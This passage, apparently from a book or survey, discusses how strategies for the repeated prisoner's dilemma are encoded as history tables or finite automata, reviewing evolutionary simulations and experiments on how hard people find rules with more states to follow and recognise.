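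A more general problem is that strings can differ in rows the player never uses and still play identically. For example, suppose a string plays exactly like tit for tat and assumes three rounds of mutual cooperation before the start. Without mistakes, the player's own last two actions always match the co-player's actions one round earlier, so only 16 of the 64 rows can come up. The other 48 letters can be anything, so about 281 trillion strings play the same way.

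Selection doesn't act on unused letters, but they can still become uniform within a population. If the whole population descends from a few ancestors, it inherits their unused letters along with the useful ones, which biologists call hitch-hiking. Axelrod could recognise such letters only because he had repeated the experiment and they settled on different values in different runs. The six letters for the imaginary rounds also varied between runs, but for a different reason. Each population fixed them early, and the rest of the string then adapted to that starting row.

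In 11 of the 40 runs, the typical player did substantially better than tit for tat, scoring at least 450 points compared with 428. These players defected in the first round and sometimes in the second, and used the reply to identify their opponent. They then exploited one of the eight opponents and cooperated with most of the others. No entry in the original tournament had managed this. Axelrod doubted that these strategies would do well elsewhere, because they were adapted to eight opponents who never changed. Without crossover, only 5 of 40 runs produced such players, a difference that is just statistically significant by the usual test.

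He also made ten runs in which the 20 strings played each other instead of the fixed opponents. Cooperation fell at first, because most of the random strings didn't respond to what the co-player did, and defecting against them scored highest. After ten or twenty generations, strings that returned cooperation began to score well with one another, and cooperation recovered.

### Machines as strings

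Axelrod's strings can't express grim trigger or contrite tit for tat, since no finite table can. To include such strategies, one has to encode machines. If each machine has 16 states, four binary digits can name any state. The string then needs 148 digits, four for the starting state and nine for each of the 16 states: one for the action, four for the next state if the co-player cooperates, and four for the next state if the co-player defects.

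*The Coevolution of Automata in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Miller, 1996) applied a genetic algorithm to finite automata that played each other, so each automaton's opponents evolved too. The automata received accurate reports of the co-player's actions in some experiments and reports with errors in others, and the strategies that evolved under the two conditions differed significantly.

Ioannou used the same approach to study errors in more detail, giving his machines both implementation errors and misperceptions. As errors became more frequent, the evolved machines had fewer states that play could reach, and they became less likely to return cooperation and less tolerant of defections. Below a certain error rate, many different machines survived and none predominated. At and above that rate, the populations converged on unconditional defection. Misperceptions lowered payoffs more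 than implementation errors did.

Ioannou concludes that the evolution of cooperation is much weaker than people had thought. The encoding may account for part of this result. His machines read only the co-player's reported action, so they can't make the repairs that TFT-ATFT and CAPRI rely on. Cooperation survived mistakes in Murase and Baek's simulations, which used tables that record both players' actions. But mistakes were also far rarer in those simulations, and players never misread an action, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show how much the encoding contributed.

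Ho (1996), in *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs*, began with a population that defected most of the time and played a game of fixed length. Without penalties, the players evolved to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when Ho penalized players for the size of their machines, but not when Ho penalized them for each switch between states.

Rubinstein's argument about unused threats may explain this, since a charge for size applies to tit for tat's punishing state whether or not the player ever uses it. A charge for switching doesn't affect two cooperating tit for tat players, because each stays in one state, but it does affect players who keep changing between cooperation and defection.

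### How many machines there are

A machine with k states has 2^k possible assignments of actions. It has 2k arrows, two from each state, and each can lead to any of the k states, which gives k^(2k) ways to draw them. If the first state is always the starting one, there are 2^k × k^(2k) machines. Many of them are the same strategy in different guises:

| States | Machines | Different strategies |
|---|---|---|
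| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 64 | 26 |
| 3 | 5,832 | 1,054 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 | 57,068 |

Each row includes the strategies in the rows above it. For example, 32 of the 64 two-state machines take the same action in both states, so each one either always cooperates or always defects.

There are 2^144 machines with 16 states, or about 2.2 × 10^43, compared with 2^64 three-round tables. But some three-round tables need more than 16 states, so each form of search covers strategies that the other misses.

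Duplicates arise in three ways:

- The numbering of the states is arbitrary. A 16-state machine in which play can reach every state has about 1.3 trillion copies that differ only in how the other 15 states are numbered.
- Some states may be out of reach from the starting one.
- Two states may lead to the same behaviour in every future, and so do the work of one.

A researcher reading an evolved machine should therefore delete the states that play can't reach and then merge the equivalent ones, as with the rows of TFT-ATFT. Ioannou measures complexity as the number of reachable states, without merging, so the measure may count equivalent states separately.

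Reducing machines to their minimal form matters even more when they can grow. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, put no limit on the number of states. In their simulations, a mutation could add a state, delete one, change a state's action or redirect an arrow. Machines in such simulations tend to get larger without behaving differently, which programmers call bloat. García and van Veelen set the rates of addition and deletion so that sizes levelled off, mainly to keep the computing time reasonable. They also reduced every machine to its minimal form before comparing it with others. Otherwise, a one-state defector and its two-state copy would count as different strategies, and an ordinary shift from one to the other would look like an invasion.

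Unused states are also easy to misread, because a 16-state machine drawn at random has, on average, about three states that play can't reach. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes an evolved 16-state machine in which two states had no role, and suggests that training can eliminate states that aren't needed, but chance alone would lead us to expect about that many.

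### The same tournament with tables, machines and neural networks

Harper and colleagues compared encodings in a single large tournament. They trained new players in several forms to score as highly as possible against more than 170 published strategies. Most of the training used an evolutionary algorithm that ran for 500 generations, with 40 players in each, of which the best ten survived. The trained players then entered a tournament of 176 strategies with matches of 200 rounds, repeated 50,000 times. They also ran a tournament in which 5 per cent of all actions were reversed at random.

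The table shows average points per round. "Noise" means a player's training included the random reversals. A dash means the player did not finish in that tournament's top 15.

| Player | No reversals | 5 per cent reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Table with 64 entries | 2.955 | – |
| Table of probabilities, trained with noise | – | 2.371 |
| 5-state machine with random moves | 2.954 | 2.392 |
| 16-state machine | 2.952 | 2.375 |
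| 16-state machine, trained with noise | 2.919 | 2.515 |
| 4-state machine | 2.910 | 2.393 |
| Small neural network | 2.912 | 2.410 |
| Small neural network, trained with noise | 2.864 | 2.534 |
| DBS, designed by people | 2.857 | 2.573 |

Without reversals, a strategy's form hardly mattered. The best table, the best machine and the best randomising machine finished within 0.003 points of one another, a smaller gap than the ordinary variation between repeats. Trained players took the top 11 places, and tit for tat won none of the 50,000 tournaments.

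The winning table's 64 entries depend on both players' last two actions and on the co-player's first two, so it isn't a history table in the sense used so far. A player using it can treat someone differently in round 200 because of what they did in round 1, as with a lasting state in a machine. Harper and colleagues found that tables that included the opening generally beat those that didn't. When they trained a table that covered only the last round, the result was the one-round version of grim trigger.

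The ranking changed when players' actions were sometimes reversed. The 16-state machine trained for these conditions earned 0.14 more per round than the table trained for them, and the neural network did slightly better still. Harper and colleagues suggest that two rounds are too few when an unexpected defection might be an accident, a test or a retaliation. The machine beat the table even though it reads only the co-player's actions, while the table records the player's own last two actions and so can show that the player has just slipped. Longer memory therefore seems to have helped more here than being able to see one's own mistakes.

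The gaps between forms are limited evidence that one form is better than another, though, because only a few trained players represent each form and luck in training can reorder them. At one time a table of probabilities outscored the table that now leads. The players had also trained against many of the strategies they later met, so the scores measure how well each form fitted a known set of opponents. DBS, which tries to work out whether a defection was deliberate, won when 5 per cent of actions were reversed but not when 1 per cent were.

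### Does the encoding decide whether cooperation evolves?

When strategies evolve against each other, the encoding can matter far more. In *Understanding representational sensitivity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with fingerprints*, Ashlock, Kim and Leahy (2006) evolved players encoded as lookup tables, finite-state machines (in two encodings), neural networks, Markov chains and several kinds of small program. The level of cooperation that emerged ranged from 0 to over 90 per cent, depending on the encoding. To compare players across encodings, they computed a "fingerprint" for each one, a signature that depends on how the strategy behaves and not on how it is encoded. They conclude that the choice of encoding dominates the behaviour of evolving players.

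A simulation in which cooperation evolves might have given the opposite result with another encoding, which is a serious problem for anyone who reports such a result. García and van Veelen argue for a more general conclusion: if the set of strategies is rich enough, every strategy is eventually displaced, and populations move between cooperation and defection forever, whatever the encoding.

Their argument rests on *indirect invasions*, in which a newcomer that does as well as the current strategy spreads, and a third strategy can then invade the newcomer. For example, a population can drift from tit for tat to unconditional cooperation, which defectors then invade. Cooperation can return through a version of tit for tat that opens with defection, which does as well among defectors as they do. Once it is common, a player who cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies the co-player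 can invade. García and van Veelen had proved earlier that every equilibrium of the repeated game is open to indirect invasion.

To check the argument by simulation, they started with unconditional defectors, let populations of 512 or 1,024 machines evolve, and used payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.75, so an average match lasted four rounds. They needed to know whether the strategy that dominated at any moment was an equilibrium, which is hard to test against infinitely many alternatives. The machine form makes it possible, because the best an opponent can do depends only on the machine's current state. For a machine in state i, with δ as the chance of another round, the opponent's best payoff V(i) satisfies

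V(i) = max over a of [(1 − δ) × u(a, λ(i)) + δ × V(μ(i, a))],

where a is the opponent's action, u the opponent's payoff in that round, λ(i) the machine's action and μ(i, a) its next state. A computer solves this by starting from low guesses and applying the formula repeatedly. The strategy is an equilibrium if the value in the starting state equals what the machine earns against itself. For tit for tat, the value is 3 in the cooperating state and 2.25 in the defecting one. A defection from the cooperating state brings 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2.25, or about 2.69. That is less than 3, so tit for tat passes.

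The simulations matched the theory. Populations cycled between cooperation and defection, and in large ones almost every dominant strategy was an equilibrium. In earlier work by the same researchers, indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the exits from equilibrium in populations above 500, and up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000.

These results are consistent with those of Ashlock and colleagues. García and van Veelen claim that cooperation always collapses and returns, but they accept that the encoding and the mutations may change how common it is. Their theory also assumes an unlimited set of strategies, while a table of fixed length allows only finitely many. A simulation can also be too short to show the cycles. Axelrod stopped after 50 generations, but Lindgren, who in 1991 evolved tables that covered up to five rounds, needed as many as 90,000 to see the cycles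 clearly.

An encoding can change the level of cooperation by changing which strategies are one mutation apart. In the two-state machine for tit for tat, changing the action in the defecting state from d to c produces an unconditional cooperator, the first step towards the collapse of cooperation. In one of Axelrod's strings where every row follows tit for tat, four letters must change before the player always cooperates, one for each row in which the player has cooperated three times and the co-player has just defected. Redirecting one arrow of the two-state machine, so that the player stays in the defecting state, produces grim trigger, which no three-round table can represent.

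## People following rules: whether states measure difficulty

Rubinstein assumed that every state costs a player something, and Ho built such costs into simulated players. Oprea (2020) measured them in people in *What Makes a Rule Complex?* He paid subjects to carry out rules written as small automata, then asked how much money they would give up to avoid doing so again. Subjects would give up more to avoid rules with more states, but they kept some states they could have dropped and replaced others with a simple count.

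### The price of a state

Oprea's subjects were 275 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each carried out 14 rules in random order. Each rule specified which of two letters to type, depending on a stream of 20 random letters shown one by one. One rule, for example, was to type x until an a appeared and then type y for the rest of the round. At the end, the computer picked one rule at random, and the subject earned $4 if all 20 answers to it were correct.

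To find the cost of a rule, Oprea compared it with a trivial one, typing the same letter every time, which paid $2. Subjects named the smallest payment for which they would take the harder rule instead. The computer then drew a payment between $2 and $6. If the draw was at least as high as the amount they had named, subjects got the harder rule and received the drawn amount. Because the amount they named did not affect the draw, it was in their interest to be honest. A subject who asked for $2.90 put the cost of the rule at 90 cents.

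Subjects saw only letters, but several of the rules are familiar strategies if x stands for cooperation, y for defection, and the random letters for the co-player's moves.

| Rule | States | Average cost | Average time | Share who made a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 2 | $0.69 | 15 seconds | 1% |
| Tit for tat | 2 | $1.00 | 57 seconds | 8% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | $1.00 | 60 seconds | 17% |
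| Tit for three tats | 4 | $1.23 | 49 seconds | 7% |
| A four-state rule with no shortcut | 4 | $1.73 | 74 seconds | 16% |
| Tit for tat, spelled out in four states | 4 | $1.79 | 73 seconds | 9% |

Adding a state to a rule raised its cost by about 24 cents, roughly a fifth of the average cost. Adding a transition raised it by 12 cents. Every state needs at least one transition, so Oprea counts only those beyond the number of states. Rules with an absorbing state, one that the subject never leaves, cost 20 cents less than similar rules without one, almost as much as removing a state would save. Each extra state added only about 10 cents to the cost of these rules, since the subject could eventually stop paying attention.

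Subjects would pay nearly twice as much to avoid following tit for three tats as to avoid following grim trigger, and tit for three tats took them more than three times as long. Its two extra states, three extra transitions and lack of an absorbing state explain most of this gap.

Fear of making mistakes explains little of these costs, because the median subject made only one mistake in 14 rules. Even among subjects who made at most one mistake, a state cost 18 cents. Subjects differed a lot. About 17 per cent put the same price on every rule, and most of these never moved the slider from its starting point. Among the rest, almost 90 per cent found states costly, but only about two thirds found transitions costly.

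Rules with more states also take longer to describe, so the estimates may partly reflect the effort of reading. Oprea's *Online Appendix for "What Makes a Rule Complex?"* includes a version that controls for the number of words in each description. The estimated cost then falls to 17 cents per state and 7 cents per transition. The word count has no clear effect, but with only 14 rules it is hard to separate from the number of states.

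### States that people could have dropped

The last rule in the table tests whether people simplify the rules they receive. Its description told subjects to type x until they saw a b, then y until they saw an a, then x until they saw a b, then y until they saw an a, and then to start over. The second half repeats the first, so the merging procedure reduces the four states to the two of tit for tat. Subjects who noticed this should have put the same price on both versions. Subjects instead priced the short version at $1.00 and the long one at $1.79, slightly above the four-state rule that has no shorter equivalent.

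A theorist who measures a strategy's complexity by its minimal machine assumes that players would reduce the strategy to that machine. Oprea's subjects mostly didn't, although the repetition was easy to spot. How hard a strategy is for a person to follow therefore seems to depend on the form in which they learned it, as well as on what it does.

Practice may make rules easier to follow. Oprea had some subjects carry out either the long version of tit for tat or the four-state rule with no shortcut ten more times. Their average time fell by about a third, and it fell more for the long version of tit for tat (37 seconds) than for the four-state rule (22 seconds). Oprea suggests that some subjects may have learned to shorten the long version. The subjects' valuations don't support this, though, because the cost of the two rules fell by about the same amount.

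Among subjects who already made almost no mistakes, practice lowered the cost of a rule by 48 cents, as much as removing two states. When Oprea changed the letters but kept the rule's structure, that reduction halved, and subjects had to build up their speed again almost from the beginning. Practice had apparently taught them a routine for particular letters more than the structure of the rule.

### Counting instead of changing state

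The machine for tit for three tats has three states that prescribe cooperation, and they differ only in how many times the co-player has defected. A person can treat them as one state and keep count. Oprea's description encouraged this by telling subjects to wait until they had seen a letter three times. Subjects put the cost of following the rule at $1.23, about 50 cents less than for the four-state rule with no shortcut. Two states cost 48 cents, so the saving is almost exactly what one would expect if counting removed two of the four states.

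Oprea describes counting with a *pushdown automaton*, a machine with states and a list of symbols that it can add to or remove from at one end. To count to three defections, it starts with two symbols on the list, removes one at each of the first two defections, and changes state at the third. It can also store a sequence of different events. Another rule required subjects to wait for an a, then a b, then another b. They found this only 12 cents cheaper than the four-state rule with no shortcut, and 29 per cent of them made a mistake, the highest share for any rule. People apparently find it much easier to remember a number than a sequence of events.

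Oprea's tit for three tats counts defections even if they don't come in a row, unlike the usual version. No history table can copy this strategy, because the co-player may cooperate for any number of rounds between defections. A player who counts only needs to remember how many defections there have been.

State counts exaggerate the difficulty of a strategy like CURE even more, because its infinitely many states also come down to a single number.

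A state combines two tasks, remembering what has happened and knowing how to respond to what comes next. In one version of Oprea's experiment, subjects could see only the latest letter and their latest answer, and in another they could see the whole sequence. Rules cost practically the same in both versions, which suggests that remembering the letters wasn't the main burden. In a third version, subjects saw all 20 letters at once and had to work out the final answer in their heads, which added about 30 cents to the cost of a rule, more than an extra state did.

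### Choosing a simpler plan

People may find a rule unpleasant and still use it when it pays more. Banovetz and Oprea (2022), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, tested whether people give up money to use rules with fewer states. Their subjects repeatedly chose between two buttons. The first button a subject pressed always paid 65 points. The other paid a fixed amount that the subject didn't know, equally likely to be 0, 65 or 100 points. After each press, the game had a 10 per cent chance of ending.

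The best plan is to try the other button immediately and go back if it pays nothing. This takes three states if the player always starts with the same button: the opening press, the other button, and the return. If the player starts with either button at random, the plan takes four, because they must also remember which button came first. Worse plans need fewer states. Always staying with the first button, or pressing buttons at random, can be done with one.

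One group of 60 people had to keep track of everything themselves. The buttons' letters and positions changed every round so that subjects couldn't rest a finger on the right key. For a second group of 60, the screen showed what each button had paid. Everyone played 20 games, and Banovetz and Oprea analyzed the last ten.

| Behaviour | Subjects kept track | Computer kept track |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the best plan | 35% | 72% |
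| Rarely tried the other button | 18% | 12% |
| Switched with little regard to past results | 42% | 3% |

Poor understanding explains some of the failures in the first group. But even among people who made at most one mistake in a quiz on the instructions, the share who followed the best plan rose from 50 to 85 per cent when the computer kept track.

The way people followed the best plan is more informative. In the first group, 75 per cent of those who understood the instructions and played optimally started with the same button nearly every time, which saves a state and is still optimal. In the second group, where starting this way saves no effort, 79 per cent didn't do it. Mistakes or inattention are unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. Banovetz and Oprea gave another group a distracting second task. Decisions took twice as long, but people's plans didn't change systematically.

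Still, the screen both recorded past payments and arranged them so that the better button was obvious. The experiment therefore shows that people avoid the combined work of remembering and interpreting, but not how much each part matters. The game also had no co-player whose strategy the subject had to anticipate.

### Recognising a rule

In a repeated game, a player also has to work out what rule the other is following. Kendall and Oprea (2024), in *On the complexity of forming mental models*, studied this task with 200 people online. Each person saw 12 random letters and a computer's response to each one, then predicted its responses to 12 more. The computer's rule was an automaton with two or three states. Afterwards, subjects described the rule in words, and could earn money if another person used the description to predict correctly.

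When only one machine with fewer than four states fitted the data, subjects got at least 11 of the 12 predictions right 41 per cent of the time. This success rate was 76 per cent for a machine that alternated between two responses, but only 5 per cent for the hardest three-state machine. The number of states explained little of the variation between machines, since the average success rate was 49 per cent for two-state machines and 32 per cent for three-state ones.

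Two of the machines were tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift, in the versions that read only the co-player's action. Oprea's subjects had put the same cost on following these two rules, but 64 per cent of Kendall and Oprea's subjects recognised tit for tat and only 22 per cent recognised win-stay, lose-shift. Both have two states and the same number of transitions, but an observer has to distinguish two cases to predict a tit for tat player's next move and four to predict a win-stay, lose-shift player's. Tit for tat depends only on the co-player's last action, while win-stay, lose-shift also depends on the player's own.

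Kendall and Oprea compared 14 measures of complexity. The two best predictors of success were the number of cases and a closely related measure, how much of the past an observer has to look at. The number of cases is in effect the number of rows in a history table after merging those that differ only in irrelevant details. The table's size therefore seems to be the better guide to how hard a strategy is to recognise, and the number of states the better guide to how hard it is to follow. This conclusion rests on eight machines, so a different selection might change the ranking.

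People also tend to infer simpler machines from the data they see. In a second set of tasks, several machines fitted the data equally well. Subjects who clearly settled on one chose the machine with the fewest cases more than two thirds of the time, compared with less than a third expected from random choice.

Subjects could not always explain the rules they predicted correctly. They gave a correct description only about 65 per cent as often as they made a correct prediction, and just over 50 per cent as often for three-state machines. One person who had just predicted a three-state machine correctly wrote that they didn't understand the pattern very well.

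*Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data in a Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a similar test with actual game histories. Subjects built finite machines to fit the histories and succeeded with unconditional, punishing and counting strategies. When several strategies fitted equally well, subjects tended to infer one that punishes. Machines that didn't fit tended to be too complex and to include forgiveness that wasn't in the data.

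### Which strategies people play

In an ordinary experiment on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, researchers see the players' moves but not their plans. To infer the plans, they usually list candidate strategies and assume that each person follows one of them with occasional slips. They then find the mix of candidates that makes the observed moves most likely. This method can't find a strategy that isn't on the list.

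Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the statistical method of inferring strategies from moves by asking people for their strategies. Subjects first played the game themselves, then specified a strategy based on the last round, which eventually played for them. In one version of the experiment, they could instead choose from a list that included strategies with longer memory. Most of the strategies chosen were unconditional defection, tit for tat or grim trigger, and their shares varied systematically with the payoffs and the chance of another round. The statistical method recovered people's strategies from their moves fairly well.

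Oprea calculated the costs of 18 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the estimated costs of states and transitions. The five with the lowest costs were the two unconditional strategies, grim trigger, tit for tat, and a version of tit for tat that opens with defection. In most published studies, these five account for more than three quarters of the strategies that people use. But most people used a strategy more complex than tit for tat in an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in which the computer sometimes changed players' actions. Simple strategies do badly when that happens, so the extra effort is more likely to be worthwhile.

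This agreement doesn't prove that people choose strategies for their simplicity. Grim trigger and tit for tat also protect their users well against defectors, and Oprea stresses that the theory needs new experiments to separate the two reasons. Jones (2014) came closer to separating them by changing the game so that cooperating required more states, and people cooperated less.

Oprea's formula also leaves out how much counting lowers a rule's cost. It gives tit for three tats a cost of about $1.73, but subjects put the cost at $1.23. It would give CAPRI, which has seven states, a cost of about $2.79, nearly three times that of tit for tat. However, the experiment included no rule with more than four states, and CAPRI may be easier to follow as five verbal rules than as a machine.

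### Strategies written as if-then rules

A table for two rounds already has 16 rows, so researchers rarely ask people to fill in longer ones. In *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Romero and Rosokha (2017) instead had subjects write rules of the form "if the last rounds went like this, then do that", each covering as many rounds as the subject wanted. Subjects also chose an opening move and a default action for histories that matched none of their rules. If several rules matched, the one covering the most rounds applied.

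Such a list is a history table in which the default replaces most of the rows. A tit for tat player needs four entries: cooperate in the first round, cooperate by default, defect after cd and defect after dd. The list grows much faster than the machine if the strategy is more forgiving:

| Strategy | Entries in the list | States in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 3 | 2 |
| Tit for tat | 4 | 2 |
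| Tit for two tats | 6 | 3 |
| Tit for three tats | 10 | 4 |

The list for tit for three tats has to name all eight combinations of the player's own last three actions, although these actions don't affect the next move. It also has to include the opening and the default. Tit for four tats would need 16 combinations but only one more state in the machine.

The experiment involved 116 students at Purdue University, and the analysis covered the 82 who did well in a quiz on the instructions. Each game had a 95 per cent chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted 20 rounds on average. Subjects played some games directly and then wrote rules while they played. In the last stage, their rules ran without them for 30 games. Writing rules didn't noticeably change how often people cooperated.

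Of the 82 subjects, 74 wrote at least one rule that covered three or more rounds, and 65 used such a rule. But when Romero and Rosokha grouped the strategies by behavior, most resembled tit for tat, grim trigger or unconditional defection, none of which needs more than one round of history. Many of the longer rules mattered only in rare situations. In particular, a significant share of subjects had a rule to defect after several rounds of mutual cooperation, perhaps to see whether they could exploit the co-player.

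These rules help explain why cooperation declined within games. In the second ten games, one group cooperated 67 per cent of the time in the first four rounds of a game and 58 per cent in the last four. A single defection after a long peace ends steady cooperation with a grim trigger or tit for tat player. A rule that defects after a long peace takes one line in the if-then format, but a machine needs a separate state for each peaceful round it counts. Romero and Rosokha's simulations show that these rules can lower cooperation without changing the results of the standard statistical method. The method may therefore classify someone as a tit for tat player and miss the line that ends cooperation.

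In a later experiment, Romero and Rosokha (2023, *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*) let people choose at random between actions, and a majority did. A table for such a strategy needs a probability in each row instead of a fixed action.

### Telling a table from a state

When people write down a strategy, the format largely determines what kind they produce. Those who give an action for each outcome of the last round, or write if-then rules about recent rounds, can only produce strategies that fit in a finite table, while those who build a machine can only produce an automaton. Grim trigger is a one-round table in Romero and Rosokha's experiment and a two-state machine in Oprea's, and the two behave identically when a computer carries them out without errors.

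Inferring strategies from moves alone is even harder when two people cooperate in every round, because they could be using grim trigger, tit for tat or many other strategies. Li and colleagues ran into this problem in their games without errors.

A better test would compare histories that end the same way but begin differently. Suppose one person has seen only five rounds of mutual cooperation, and another has seen the same five rounds after an early defection. If people in the second position regularly act differently, they can't be using a table of five rounds, though they could be using a table of six. Games in real experiments are finite, so a long enough table can always reproduce what people did, and so can a machine with enough states. The data can show how far back people's decisions depend on the past, but not in what form people remember it.

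Random choice complicates such a test. If someone cooperates after cc nine times out of ten, the exception may be random, or it may be a response to something before the last round. Asking people for their probabilities, as Romero and Rosokha did, helps distinguish these explanations. But Kendall and Oprea's results suggest that some people follow rules they can't describe.

Oprea's two versions of tit for tat offer indirect evidence, because they produced the same behaviour and differed only in how they were described. The large difference in cost suggests that people hold a rule in roughly the form in which they learned it. If so, whether they use a table or a state may depend on how they were taught the strategy. One could check this by teaching the same strategy to one group as a table and to another as a machine, and comparing their costs, speed and mistakes.
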